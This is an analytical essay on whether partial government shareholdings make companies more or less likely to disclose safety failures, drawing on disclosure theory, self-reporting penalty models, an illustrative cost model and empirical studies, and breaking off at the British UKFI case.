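# How partial state ownership changes a company's incentives to disclose safety failures

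## What partial state ownership is, and who hears about a safety failure

Partial state ownership means that a government, or a fund it controls, holds some but not all of a company's shares. Such companies include oil producers, airlines, banks and chipmakers. When one of them finds a dangerous fault in something it builds or runs, its managers must decide whom to tell. Does having the government as a shareholder make them more likely to disclose the fault?

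Partial state ownership could plausibly make a company more or less likely to disclose a safety failure. A government has a duty to protect the public, and a shareholder is well placed to ask awkward questions. But the government's shares lose value when bad news comes out, its ministers may look foolish, and the agency that ought to punish the company is part of the same state. The question has some urgency in the United States, where the Council on Foreign Relations' tracker, *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, lists thirty deals since January 2025 that involve direct government ownership. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, the head of OpenAI has reportedly floated the idea that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5 percent of their equity.

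Part of the difficulty is that "the government owns some of it" covers arrangements with very little in common. So does "the company told".

### What a stake brings with it

In the simplest case a 10 percent stake is a tenth of the company, with a matching claim on its profits and assets. Most deals are messier than that, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, a briefing from a Washington research institute. Shares carry several kinds of right, and the parties can bargain over each. Moyer (2026), in *A Strategic Investor*, a paper on US defence investments, distinguishes among others the rights to money, to control and to information. The usual bundles are roughly these:

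| Form of stake | Money | Control | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting common shares | A share of profits, behind preferred holders | Votes on directors and major transactions | What the company owes every shareholder, and more if the holder has a director on the board |
| Non-voting shares | Usually the same as common shares | Little or none | What the company owes every shareholder |
| Preferred shares | A claim ahead of common shares | Often a board seat or vetoes, depending on the contract | Depends on the contract |
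| Warrant (an option to buy shares later at a set price) | A gain if the share price rises | None until the holder buys | None until the holder buys |
| Golden share | Often none | A veto over named decisions, sometimes a director | Depends on the terms and on whether there is a director |

These are only defaults, and governments often agree to different terms. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense agreed to take $400 million of convertible preferred shares in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets, and a warrant for more. Preferred holders often get board seats, but Moyer reports that the department got neither seats nor votes, even though CSIS puts its stake at 15 percent and describes it as the company's largest shareholder. Instead it got covenants, which are binding promises about which plants the company will build and whom it may deal with. If the company breaks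 them, the department can demand its loans back or stop buying. A covenant could also require the company to report accidents. The contract is therefore a much better guide to what a government will hear than the size of its stake. The government's 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel is also passive, with no board seat and a promise to vote with the board on most matters.

Golden shares give a government much control with little or no money at risk. *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European corporate governance institute ECGI, recounts how the British government made them famous in the 1980s, when it sold utilities and defence companies but kept a single share in many of them that could block a takeover. Moyer describes the extreme version, an override on any decision that comes to a board vote, but most real golden shares are narrower. The one that the US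 government obtained in U.S. Steel in 2025 confers no economic benefit, according to the law firm Cravath, which relied on media reports. It carries vetoes over matters such as cuts to planned investment and the relocation of jobs. Datta, in *Evaluating a new tool*, considers these vetoes of doubtful relevance to national security, and they have even less to do with safety. If news of a dangerous furnace reached the government through this share, it would probably come through the board seat attached to it. Trump (2025), in *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, gave that seat to a serving Commerce Department lawyer. By contrast, the Australian shipbuilder Austal's arrangement with the Commonwealth gives the government information rights over Austal's defence shipbuilding subsidiary as well as vetoes.

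Some "golden shares" are rules of public law that favour the state rather than special shares, as *Recent Golden Share Cases in the Jurisprudence of the Court of Justice* points out. Germany's Volkswagen Law was one example. It capped any shareholder's votes at 20 percent and set the blocking minority, the share of votes needed to stop a major decision, at the same level. Neither provision would have appeared in the share register. The European Court of Justice's *The Volkswagen Law Restricts the Free Movement of Capital* (2007) announced the ruling against both.

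It also matters which part of the state holds the shares. A ministry that hears of a fault is closer than an investment manager to both the people who can act on it and the people it would embarrass. *Investors, Financiers, and Entrepreneurs* (Omarova, 2026) compares several arrangements. Norway's oil fund is technically an account at the central bank. The finance ministry writes the guidelines, and a unit of the bank invests the money in small stakes that total almost 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares. Such a shareholder probably learns most things when other investors do, but it can still press a company in private. After several years of talks, the fund persuaded the Italian oil company Eni to end its onshore operations in the Niger Delta.

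Germany's development bank, KfW, is closer to the government. The finance ministry supervises it directly, and KfW takes strategic stakes when the federal government instructs it to. Singapore's Temasek is a holding company whose only shareholder is the finance ministry, and it holds controlling stakes in companies including Singapore Airlines. A former chairman of Temasek explained that the idea was to keep the government out of managing businesses. Under this structure, news of a safety failure passes through at least one more office before it reaches a minister. At U.S. Steel, the president holds the golden share himself and the director is a government employee, so there is almost no one between the company and the government.

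### Shareholder, regulator, customer, rescuer

A government that owns shares in a company may also regulate it, buy from it, and be expected to rescue it. The US government, for example, owns shares in MP Materials and is also a customer, because the Department of Defense guaranteed a minimum price and agreed to buy the company's output.

None of these other roles requires shares. A navy buys warships from builders in which the state owns nothing, and a safety agency inspects every plant in an industry, whoever owns it. In 2008 the US government aided private banks, insurers and carmakers. A government can even have an owner's financial interest in a company without owning any of it. CSIS describes an arrangement in which the government holds no stake in the chip designers Nvidia and AMD but receives part of their revenue from certain sales to China in exchange for permitting them.

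Any argument that blames silence on state ownership has to account for the company's other ties to the state. Suppose that a partly state-owned shipbuilder hides a defect. Its managers may have been protecting the minister who holds the shares. They may instead have feared losing the next contract because the navy is their only customer, in which case a wholly private shipbuilder would have done the same. Isolating the effect of the shares requires a comparison with a company that has the same regulator, customer and prospects of rescue but no state shareholder, and such comparisons are rare.

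The roles also reinforce one another. Once a government owns part of a weak company, it has a reason to keep funding it, since letting it fail would mean admitting a loss. Moyer takes this point from the Hungarian economist János Kornai, who observed that loss-making firms under socialism could count on a bailout and called this the soft budget constraint. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2025), a non-binding standard for governments that own companies, warns that creditors sometimes assume the state backs such a company's debts. This assumption is called an implicit guarantee when no law obliges the government to pay.

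A government's interests as an owner can also conflict with its aims as a regulator. Datta gives the hypothetical case of a new Intel chip that would earn a great deal in China. The US government would gain from the exports as a shareholder, but as a regulator it has long tried to restrict such exports. A product recall would create the same conflict, because the regulator may think the recall is overdue while the department holding the shares will see how much it would cost the company.

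The problem resembles regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. In the usual account, the company lobbies, supplies the facts the regulator depends on, and offers the regulator's staff their next jobs. State ownership could lead to the same result with less effort from the company, because the pressure comes from inside the government, perhaps from a finance ministry that wants its dividend. The OECD refers to the "intra-governmental friction" that arises when regulators bring enforcement actions against companies the government controls. It recommends separating the officials who hold the shares from those who regulate the market and from those who buy from the company.

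Still, a regulator can have a conflict of interest without being captured. Some regulators are willing to fine a company their own government owns, and private companies capture regulators too. The evidence to look for is lenient enforcement, meaning that the regulator penalises the state's company less often or less severely than others for the same violation.

### Four audiences for bad news

"Disclosure", like "ownership", can mean several things. A company can tell its regulator, the state shareholder, its investors generally, or the public about a failure, and it can tell any one of them without telling the others.

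Suppose the transport ministry owns 12 percent of a company that makes brakes for passenger trains, and has one director on its board. In January a test engineer finds that a valve sticks in severe cold, and the chief executive tells the board. The law requires the company to notify the rail safety regulator only when a brake fails in service, and none has yet. The government's director therefore knows about the valve, but the regulator, which could take the trains out of service, does not. The other investors aren't told either, because new valves will cost too little to affect the share price. Under a stricter law, the regulator would receive a confidential notice in January, but if the chief executive kept the matter from the board, the ministry might first read about it in a newspaper.

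These audiences hear about different failures because the rules for each serve a different purpose. Investors are entitled to material information, which the OECD defines as information whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence an investor's assessment of the company's value. A sticking valve can endanger hundreds of people but be cheap to replace, and a near miss may cost nothing, so neither is necessarily material to investors. A safety regulator would want to know about both.

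Under the OECD's guidelines, all shareholders should receive material information at the same time, and the state should get no more information from a partly privatised company than its shareholding entitles it to. These rules sensibly protect other investors. So a government that buys shares to hear about dangers early is, to some extent, hoping for something good corporate governance forbids, at least where the news would affect the share price. It could instead ask for the information openly as a regulator, without owning shares.

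Some disclosure is mandatory, because a law, licence, stock exchange rule or contract obliges the company to tell a particular audience. The rest is voluntary. The brake maker had no duty to notify the regulator in January, but was free to do so. A duty may also be owed to only one audience. If a shareholders' agreement entitles a ministry to safety reports, the company must send them to the ministry, but the agreement doesn't entitle the public to see them.

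How a state shareholder could make a difference depends on whether the company has a duty to report the failure. Where a duty exists, managers can break it or persuade themselves that the event fell just short of the reporting threshold. Much then depends on whether anybody checks, so a lenient regulator would matter a great deal. Where there is no duty, there is nothing to enforce, and an owner can influence disclosure only through what it asks of managers and how it treats those who bring bad news. The OECD encourages companies with a state shareholder, including a minority one, to tell shareholders more than the law requires when this would build confidence, with due regard to the burden. A government can repeat that request at every annual meeting, but the company doesn't have to comply.

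### How far the evidence reaches

Much of the available evidence comes from companies in which the state holds a majority or all of the shares. Musacchio and Lazzarini treat majority and minority state investment as two different models of state capitalism. The distinction matters because a majority owner can normally replace a chief executive who concealed a fault, or one who revealed it, while the holder of a tenth of the shares has to persuade others to do so. Managers probably fear a majority owner more and tell it more, so findings about majority-owned companies may well overstate the effect of a small stake.

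Simply scaling the findings down would be a mistake, however. The Roosevelt Institute's *The Role of State Ownership* notes that the government is the largest shareholder in a number of companies where it holds only a minority. A golden share can also confer more control than a third of the ordinary stock. The government's powers as regulator and customer, such as an agency's power to close a plant, do not shrink with its shareholding either.

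The other limitation is that much of the evidence concerns financial failures. In banks and mortgage companies, the nearest thing to a safety failure is a hidden loss or serious misconduct, which differs from a cracked dam in ways that affect disclosure. A large loss is material to investors by definition, and auditors look for it every year, but a crack may not appear in the accounts until the dam gives way. A government that backs a bank can also repay its lenders in full, but it can do nothing comparable for the people who live below a dam. Each case therefore needs to be labeled with both the size of the state's stake and the type of failure. If a fully state-owned bank concealed its losses, that is evidence about full ownership and financial failure, and applying it to a 10 percent stake in a company whose product can kill people requires further argument.

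## When a company gains by reporting a failure

Any company that finds a fault in its own product has reasons to report it and reasons to keep quiet, whoever its shareholders are. A state shareholder matters only by strengthening or weakening those reasons. Economists have studied them in two separate literatures. One is about what investors and customers conclude from a company's silence, and the other is about how regulators should set penalties so that offenders come forward. Neither is about state ownership, and the first is mostly about share prices and sales rather than safety.

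### Why silence can look like bad news

A company can gain by volunteering bad news if buyers would otherwise assume something worse. Grossman (1981) explains why in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, using boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the law forbids lying but not silence. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and got a better price. The buyer likewise takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven, so the seller gains nothing by being vague. The result doesn't depend on competition or reputation, because Grossman's seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again.

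The same thing can happen with safety. Suppose that 100 companies make train brakes and their inspection scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Investors pay in proportion to the score they expect. If only the makers with scores above 90 publish, the rest average 45, so every maker between 45 and 90 would gain by publishing too. Once those makers publish, the rest average about 22, and those above that average would gain by publishing. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst maker has nothing to gain. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give a similar example with students' grades.

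Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, extends the argument to "persuasion games", in which an interested party gives evidence to a decision-maker. One of his examples is a regulated company and its regulator. If communication costs nothing and the regulator can tell when the company is withholding information, the regulator should assume that the missing information is very unfavourable. The company's best response is then to disclose everything. On this argument, a sceptical regulator would hardly need a law that compels disclosure.

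But these conditions are hard to meet. Milgrom points out that the regulator must in effect be able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." He also finds that when a buyer can absorb only a few of the seller's many pieces of evidence, the seller may show only the most favourable ones. An inspectorate with six engineers is in roughly this position when a plant produces thousands of test readings. The inspectors can guess that they are seeing the best readings and rate the plant lower, but they still won't see the reading they would need to identify a valve that is about to stick.

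### How companies get away with silence

One explanation for why companies keep bad news to themselves is that outsiders often can't tell whether there is any news. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) set out to explain why managers withhold information that would move the share price but wouldn't help competitors. In the version of his theory that Smith works through, some managers have learned nothing and can't prove it, so managers who have learned something bad can pass as uninformed.

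Suppose that 25 of the 100 brake makers have had no inspection. Of the other 75, the 25 with scores below about 33 keep quiet. The uninspected companies' scores would average 50, and the bad scores average about 17. Investors can't tell the two groups apart, so they value every silent company at about 33. A maker with a score of 20 therefore does better by saying nothing. The more uninspected companies there are, the more companies with bad scores can hide among them.

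This explanation probably matters more for safety failures than for financial results. Smith doubts that it fits profit forecasts, because a company almost certainly knows something useful about its own earnings. But a company that reports no near misses may have had none or twenty, and investors have little evidence of which is true. Mandatory tests would help, because a company that is required to test can't pretend to have no results.

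Disclosure can also be costly. *Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001), a survey of the field, describes Verrecchia's 1983 result that if publishing information costs something, companies publish good news and withhold the rest. In the example of the 100 inspected brake makers, if publishing costs each one the equivalent of ten points, makers that score below 20 stay silent. A maker with exactly 20 would be left with ten after the cost of publishing, the same as it would get by staying silent, because the silent makers' average score is ten. Investors know that silent companies have low scores, but they can't tell a score of 2 from a score of 18, and that difference may matter to a passenger on the train.

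In Verrecchia's account, the most convincing cost of disclosure is that competitors learn something useful. A company that reports a safety failure may also face a fine, a halted production line or an angry minister. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarises Verrecchia's later result that a company loses more by withholding precise information than vague information. Early warnings of a fault are usually vague, so companies may find them easier to withhold.

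Managers often disclose bad news, and Smith cites an estimate that they do so more often than these theories can explain. The likely reason is that managers in the models care only about today's share price, whereas real managers may want a reputation for candour or fear a lawsuit if the news comes out late. An account of safety failures therefore needs to include what happens to a company that stays silent and gets caught.

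### Lower penalties for owning up

The standard treatment of self-reporting is Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). In its basic model, the authority examines people at random. An offender who cares only about the average cost reports if the penalty for reporting is no greater than the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If the fine for getting caught is $200 million and the chance of getting caught is one half, a company will report when the fine for reporting is $100 million or less.

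The authority can offer this discount without encouraging offences. The company would pay $100 million for certain, the same amount it expected to pay before, so breaking the rule is no more tempting. The authority also saves the cost of examining those who confess. Kaplow and Shavell add that early reports can limit the damage, for example when a company has spilled something toxic.

Kaplow and Shavell think that many offenders keep quiet because the discounts for reporting are often too small, given how unlikely offenders are to get caught. Some offenders also underestimate the risk of getting caught, know that their own circumstances make discovery unlikely, or don't realise they have broken a rule. For instance, a company may not know that the law regulates a chemical it uses.

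US prosecutors have recently moved towards very large discounts. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025), in *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement*, report that in May 2025 the head of the Justice Department's criminal division promised not to charge companies that report voluntarily, cooperate fully and put matters right. The federal prosecutor's office for the Southern District of New York has since offered to forgo prosecution and fines for companies that report fraud, even after whistleblowers or the press have exposed it, if they make reasonable efforts to compensate the victims. Offering this much to companies whose fraud is already exposed is hard to reconcile with Kaplow and Shavell, who would give a large discount when the authorities have little evidence and a small one when they already have plenty.

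### A model of the choice

Kaplow and Shavell count only the penalties. A company that reports a failure also suffers from the news itself, since customers leave and lenders charge more, and a company with a state shareholder may have embarrassed a minister. The model below adds these costs. It is an illustration, not a published result, and its numbers describe no real company. It starts at the point where a company has found a failure that no outsider knows about. Five quantities matter:

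- **L** is the loss when the failure becomes known, such as the cost of repairs, lost sales and dearer borrowing.
- **P** is the political cost, meaning the harm that the news does to officials linked to the company, to the extent that its managers expect to pay for it.
- **s** is the penalty if the company reports the failure itself.
- **S** is the penalty if the company hides the failure and gets caught.
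- **p** is the chance of discovery if the company says nothing.

A company that reports pays L + P + s for certain. A company that hides the failure pays L + P + S, but only with probability p. It therefore reports if

L + P + s < p(L + P + S),

which is the same as

(1 − p)(L + P) < pS − s.

The left side of the second version is what the company can expect to save by hiding the failure. The right side is the extra penalty it can expect for hiding it. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule the extra penalty only has to be zero or more, but here it has to exceed the saving.

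In the base case L is 100, P is 0, s is 20, S is 200 and p is 0.5, with costs in millions of dollars. Reporting costs 120. Hiding costs 300 half the time, or 150 on average, so the company reports. It would report at any chance of discovery above 0.4. Each of the other cases differs from the base case only in what the second column lists.

| Case | What changes | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
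|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | Nothing | 120 | 150 | Report |
| Lenient regulator | s = 10, S = 100 | 110 | 100 | Hide |
| Political cost | P = 80 | 200 | 190 | Hide |
| Secrecy | p = 0.3 | 120 | 90 | Hide |
| Watchful shareholder | p = 0.7 | 120 | 210 | Report |
| Guarantee | L = 40 | 60 | 120 | Report |
| Guarantee and weaker scrutiny | L = 40, p = 0.2 | 60 | 48 | Hide |

The lenient regulator halves both penalties, so a company that reports a failure still pays a tenth of what it would pay if caught. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, this would not change the company's decision, because both sides of the comparison shrink in proportion. It matters here because the regulator cannot halve L, the loss from customers leaving, and the reduced threat of a penalty no longer makes up for that loss. With these numbers, cutting both penalties by more than three-eighths makes the company hide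 the failure.

A regulator could instead be lenient only towards companies that report. If s falls to zero and S stays at 200, reporting costs 100 and hiding costs 150, so the company has an even stronger reason to report. A claim that regulators go easy on state-owned companies therefore needs to specify which penalty they reduce. Publicly owned utilities offer the best test of this claim. Political pressure could lower both penalties. *Countering Capture* (Arlen, 2022) argues that companies use political influence to weaken enforcement.

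Political cost, by contrast, makes bad news more damaging to the company without changing the penalties. In the base case the company prefers to report unless P exceeds 60, so at the table's value of 80 it hides the failure. However, the model applies the same P whether the company confesses or gets caught, which may be wrong. A minister can survive a brake recall more easily than a headline about a concealed defect. If P is 80 after a report but more than 100 after a failed cover-up, the company goes back to reporting. Cases such as Volkswagen's can help to show whether managers expect a failed cover-up to have a higher political cost.

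Secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve with discounts. When the chance of discovery is 0.3, as it might be at a defence contractor whose work is classified, even complete forgiveness (s = 0) fails, because reporting still costs 100 while hiding costs 90. The regulator would have to raise S above 300 or make discovery more likely.

An attentive shareholder could raise p, the chance that a failure reaches someone who will act on it. This is the best argument in the model for a government stake. But if a director appointed by a ministry hears about a sticking valve and tells nobody, p does not rise, and the company faces neither the penalty nor the loss.

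### Why a guarantee can encourage reporting

In the model, a government guarantee by itself makes a company more inclined to report a failure, even though the company has less to fear from its lenders. Suppose an implicit guarantee reassures the lenders and L falls from 100 to 40. The company now pays 60 less if it reports. It also pays 60 less if it hides the failure and gets caught, but that happens only half the time, so the expected cost of hiding falls by only 30. Anything that lowers L favours reporting, because a company that reports always bears L, while one that hides may escape it.

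But lenders who expect a rescue also have less reason to look closely at the company. If they stop asking questions and the chance of discovery falls to 0.2, hiding costs only 48 and the company hides. With L at 40, the company switches to hiding when p drops below 0.25, so the guarantee does harm only if it cuts the chance of discovery by at least half. The mortgage agencies and German public banks provide some of the evidence on whether real guarantees weaken scrutiny that much.

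A guarantee also weakens the company's incentive to prevent failures. In the base case, a failure costs the company 120, because it will choose to report, so it would pay up to 120 to prevent a failure that was otherwise certain. With the guarantee, a failure costs only 60, so a repair priced at 90 is no longer worth making. The guaranteed company is more willing to report failures and may well have more of them. A regulator who counted incident reports would see the number rise but couldn't tell from the count alone which effect was responsible.

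Generous discounts for self-reporting raise the same difficulty. If the regulator in the base case waives s, a failure costs the company 100 instead of 120, and a repair priced at 110 no longer pays. Admati and colleagues develop this objection for deliberate misconduct. In their model, deep discounts can shorten the misconduct but still increase the total harm, because misconduct becomes more profitable while it lasts and companies do more of it. They assume that enforcement is too weak to deter misconduct, which fits tax fraud better than an accidental defect such as a cracked casting. Even so, Kaplow and Shavell's own analysis implies that a discount larger than offenders need to come forward will lead some people to commit offences they would otherwise have avoided.

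### Faults that nobody looks for

The company in the model already knows about its failure. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, considered the earlier decision of whether to look for wrongdoing. Under strict liability, a company is liable for its employees' wrongdoing however careful it has been. That gives the company a reason to prevent wrongdoing, but it can also discourage internal investigations, because they produce the evidence that prosecutors need.

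*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) generalizes the point by separating prevention from "policing". Preventive measures, such as financial controls or better pay for honest managers, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance of punishment. Policing means monitoring, investigating and reporting misconduct, which makes punishment more likely. Strict liability encourages prevention much more reliably than it encourages policing. The paper is mainly about intentional wrongdoing, but Arlen and Kraakman think its basic conclusions also hold for accidents under strict liability.

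Suppose that the brake maker's valves do stick in the cold, but it has never tested them at low temperatures. If it doesn't test them, the chance that the fault comes to light is 0.3, and the expected cost is 90. A test would create records and tell several engineers the result, raising the chance to 0.5. At that risk, the company would report the fault, at a cost of 120. Testing therefore leaves it 30 worse off, even before it has paid for the test. The company has a reason not to test precisely because it would report what it found. Waiving the penalty for reporting wouldn't remove that reason, since testing would still cost 100, compared with 90 for not testing.

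A heavier penalty for companies that didn't look for failures could help. Here it would have to exceed 300. Arlen and Kraakman recommend a scheme broadly like this, with high penalties and large reductions for companies that monitor, investigate and report. Even a company that did all of this would pay a substantial amount, equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that it kept a reason to prevent failures. They judged that the US sentencing guidelines of the time failed to create the right incentives, even though the guidelines reduced penalties for companies with compliance programmes.

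The example ignores that testing lets a company repair a fault before anyone gets hurt. Similarly, a hidden failure never gets worse in the main model. In practice, a valve that sticks in a laboratory may later stick on a crowded train, and the loss would then be far greater than the cost of a recall. In the secrecy case, the company would report after all if it expected L to more than double by the time the failure came out. Managers who take that possibility seriously will look harder for faults and report more of them than these numbers imply.

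But managers don't bear the same costs as the company. A chief executive who plans to leave in two years may think the failure has only a 0.2 chance of coming out before then, in which case hiding it costs 60 and reporting it costs 120. Verrecchia's survey also covers models in which managers withhold information because outsiders would use it to judge their ability. Managers could be fined personally, but Admati and colleagues show how shareholders who profit from misconduct can undo such fines by giving managers a larger stake in the profits or insuring them against the penalty. A government shareholder that cared about safety could vote against these contracts, but with a tenth of the shares it would need other investors to vote with it.

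## What the state shareholder learns, and whether the public learns it too

An attentive shareholder can discourage a company from staying silent about a failure only if it learns of the failure and then tells someone who can act. Governments seem well suited to both. Most studies that compare companies don't test this directly, because they measure how much a company publishes rather than what happens to a particular piece of bad news. The British banks that the state rescued in 2008 and 2009 provide better evidence, because researchers can trace individual reports through them.

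### Why a government might make a good shareholder

Someone who owns a few hundred shares in a brake maker has little reason to study its test results and no means of getting them. A government with 12 percent has a reason to study them and a way to get them, since the chairman will probably agree to a meeting if it asks for one. It often holds its shares for years, so managers can admit to an expensive fault without fearing that it will sell immediately. Unlike most investors, it also bears some of the harm when a train crashes, because it may run the ambulances and hospitals. Its ministers answer to a parliament and to public auditors, who may later ask what the ministry knew.

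*Corporate Governance and Valuation of GLCs in Singapore* (Ang and Ding, 2001) compared eight government-linked companies with eight similar ones between 1990 and 2000, and found that greater transparency went with a lower company value in the short run. Sixteen companies are too few to establish much. But if transparency does lower a company's value at first, a state shareholder that plans to stay for decades can accept the loss more easily than a fund that must report its returns every quarter.

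Some governments have used their position as shareholders to ask for more disclosure than the law requires. Sweden has required all its state-owned companies to report on sustainability since 2007, under stricter rules than private companies face, according to the OECD's *Sustainability reporting and disclosure*. Finland's state-owned companies must report their greenhouse gas emissions every year, including indirect ones. A parliament could impose the same duties on every company, but an owner can often act sooner.

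The best support for this optimistic view comes from Singapore, where Eng and Mak (2003), in *Corporate Governance and Voluntary Disclosure*, scored companies on the strategic, financial and non-financial information they published voluntarily. Companies with significant government ownership scored higher. Other large shareholders made no difference, so having a big owner who asks questions doesn't by itself explain the result. Companies whose managers owned less of the stock also disclosed more, as did larger companies and those with less debt.

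One explanation is that the government demanded openness. Temasek let managers run its companies, but it wanted decision-making to be transparent and reserved a say in the choice of chief executive. Eng and Mak had another explanation in mind, which is that state ownership weakens the discipline on managers, so companies disclose more to reassure other investors. Similarly, Ang and Ding report that after the telephone company SingTel lost a takeover battle in 2000, Singapore's prime minister conceded that the state's shareholdings were hindering expansion abroad, because foreigners wrongly believed that the government ran the companies. A company with that reputation has a strong reason to publish more than its rivals do, but much less reason to publish a fault that would confirm the suspicion.

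Eng and Mak also found that companies with more outside directors disclosed less, which is awkward for the optimistic view. Directors who can see the internal papers may feel less need for public ones, and if so, a ministry with a director on the board could reduce disclosure in the same way.

Investors may also learn no more when a company discloses more. Share prices generally reflect more about future earnings when companies voluntarily disclose more. Luo, Courtenay and Hossain (2006), in *The effect of voluntary disclosure, ownership structure and proprietary cost*, found this link weaker where a government owned shares. Those companies may have filled their reports with material of little use to investors, or investors may not have believed them.

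### Less transparency in most other places

Singapore is unusual, and comparisons across countries mostly point the other way. Bushman, Piotroski and Smith (2004) found that financial transparency was lower in countries where governments owned more of the shares. They suggested that politicians may want to hide what they and their friends take from the companies, or that a well-meaning government may supervise companies from the inside and see no need for public information. The second explanation is more interesting for safety because it doesn't require anyone to behave badly. A ministry that learns about a sticking valve may order a repair without thinking to tell the passengers.

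Guedhami, Pittman and Saffar (2007), in *Auditor Choice in Privatized Firms*, looked for the same pattern inside companies. They studied 176 privatizations in 32 countries between 1980 and 2002 to see whether each company hired a Big Four auditor, one of the largest international accounting firms, which researchers generally regard as stricter than the rest. A company at the upper quartile of state ownership was 31 percent less likely to hire one than a company at the lower quartile. Foreign ownership had almost exactly the opposite effect. The average company had an 18 percent chance of using a Big Four auditor while the government owned it outright, and a nearly 58 percent chance after privatization.

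Not all of that jump can be due to the state's departure, since privatization also brings in new investors who want audited accounts they can trust. Choosing a cheaper auditor also doesn't prove that a company has something to hide. Guedhami and colleagues point out that a company that can borrow cheaply through its political connections has less need to impress lenders with its accounts. In the published version of 2009, they add that the effect of state ownership was stronger in countries with weaker governance. This is a reason for caution in applying the result to a country like Norway, and it may help reconcile the result with the one from Singapore.

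Guedhami and colleagues also cite a 2006 paper by Bushman and Piotroski that is more relevant to safety failures than most of this literature. In countries where the state was more involved in the economy, companies recognized good news earlier in their accounts and bad news later. The finding is about countries and profits, but safety regulators also fear delays in reporting bad news.

Politics may affect disclosure through the company's board. Of 245 privatized companies that Boubakri, Cosset and Saffar examined, 87 had a current or former politician as a director, and such directors were more common where the government had kept a larger stake. A politician on the board may insist on hearing about dangers, but managers may also be especially reluctant to report problems that would embarrass him.

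### Small stakes in private companies

Most of these studies include companies that the state controls or used to control. Evidence closer to the minority stakes now under discussion comes from China, where state funds have bought into many private companies. *State capital participation and corporate environmental engagement*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, covers 2,741 listed companies with private controlling shareholders from 2009 to 2021. About 44 percent had received state capital. Those companies spent more on environmental protection, by roughly a fifth of the average, scored better on an environmental index and on an outside agency's ratings, and emitted less toxic pollution.

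Wang and colleagues had also thought the opposite result possible, because a state shareholder might protect a company from inspectors, and local officials with growth targets might overlook pollution from a company in which their own government had invested. In these data, the benefits of state investment seem to have outweighed those effects. State capital made it easier for the companies to get finance and brought them more press coverage, online attention and analysts. In terms of the model in the last section, such attention raises the chance of discovery even if the state shareholder never asks a question.

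The effect was stronger where managers had no political connections, which suggests that friendly relations with officials did not produce it. Environmental performance also got worse when the state sold its stake, which is better evidence than a single comparison between companies with and without a state shareholder. Still, only one of the four parts of the index measures disclosure, and a company can spend heavily on filters without disclosing a leak.

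The wider literature doesn't settle the matter. Velte (2026), in *Does State Ownership Impact Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR)*, reviewed 92 studies of state ownership and companies' social and environmental conduct. The Chinese studies tend to find that state ownership improves conduct, but their results on reporting are mixed. Of those that Velte lists, five found that state ownership increased reporting, seven found that it reduced it, and six found no significant effect. Only eight of the 92 studies examined a single country within the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, while 40 examined China. Researchers also disagreed about what counts as state ownership, with some setting the threshold at 5 percent of the shares and others at 10 or 20.

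### Two problems with the comparisons

What economists call selection effects can make state ownership look better or worse than it is. Governments tend to keep stakes in large, prominent and heavily regulated companies, such as airlines and power producers, which would probably publish a lot under any owner. Researchers can adjust for size fairly easily, but prominence is harder to adjust for. Rescues create the reverse problem. If a government buys shares only in banks that are about to collapse, a survey a few years later will show that state-owned banks had more scandals, because hidden losses helped bring them down.

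The usual remedies are to follow the same company before and after the state becomes a shareholder, or to find a state purchase unrelated to the company's condition. Velte found that 58 of the 92 studies used none of the standard methods. Studying what happens when the state sells its stake, as Wang and colleagues did, helps somewhat. But governments also choose when to sell, and a fund that expects trouble may sell beforehand.

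The other problem is what the scores measure. In *Corporate governance, ownership structure and voluntary disclosure*, Ho and Taylor built one for Malaysian companies. They began with 151 items that a company might mention in its annual report, and two accountants struck out those that were irrelevant or compulsory, leaving 85 in five groups: strategy, finance, directors and managers, forecasts, and social responsibility. A company's score is the share of applicable items that it mentions, with every item counting the same.

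Suppose that the brake maker covers 60 of the 85 items, for a score of 71 percent, and says nothing about its valve. Disclosing the valve problem in full would have raised the score to 72, but only if the list included a product safety item that the company had not already covered. A paragraph about its forecasts would have raised the score by the same amount. Because the accountants removed compulsory items, the score also leaves out any incident report that the law requires, and a confidential notice to a regulator wouldn't appear in an annual report anyway. A company's score is therefore decent evidence of its general willingness to publish information, but very poor evidence of whether it would disclose the valve problem.

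Official reporting rules have a similar gap. The OECD's *Ownership and Governance of State-Owned Enterprises 2024* (2024) reports that 38 of 44 jurisdictions require at least some state-owned companies to describe their material risks. But describing the risk of brake failure is different from disclosing that a valve has stuck. The OECD also found that companies often report to a state authority on the public services they provide without including this information in their annual reports. In Belgium and Switzerland, most such reports to ministries are unpublished. These reports concern objectives rather than accidents, but they show how easily a government can receive information from a company it owns without the public receiving it too.

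### An owner at arm's length

After the financial crisis of 2008, the British government owned more than 80 percent of Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) and, at the peak in 2009, about 43 percent of Lloyds. The government didn't want ministers deciding who got a loan, so in November 2008 the Treasury set up UK Financial Investments (UKFI), a small company it owned outright, to look after the shares. UKFI was supposed to behave like an engaged institutional investor. It voted at shareholder meetings, discussed strategy and pay with the banks' boards, and left the running of the banks to their managers. Its main aim was to protect the value of the taxpayers' investment and eventually sell the shares.

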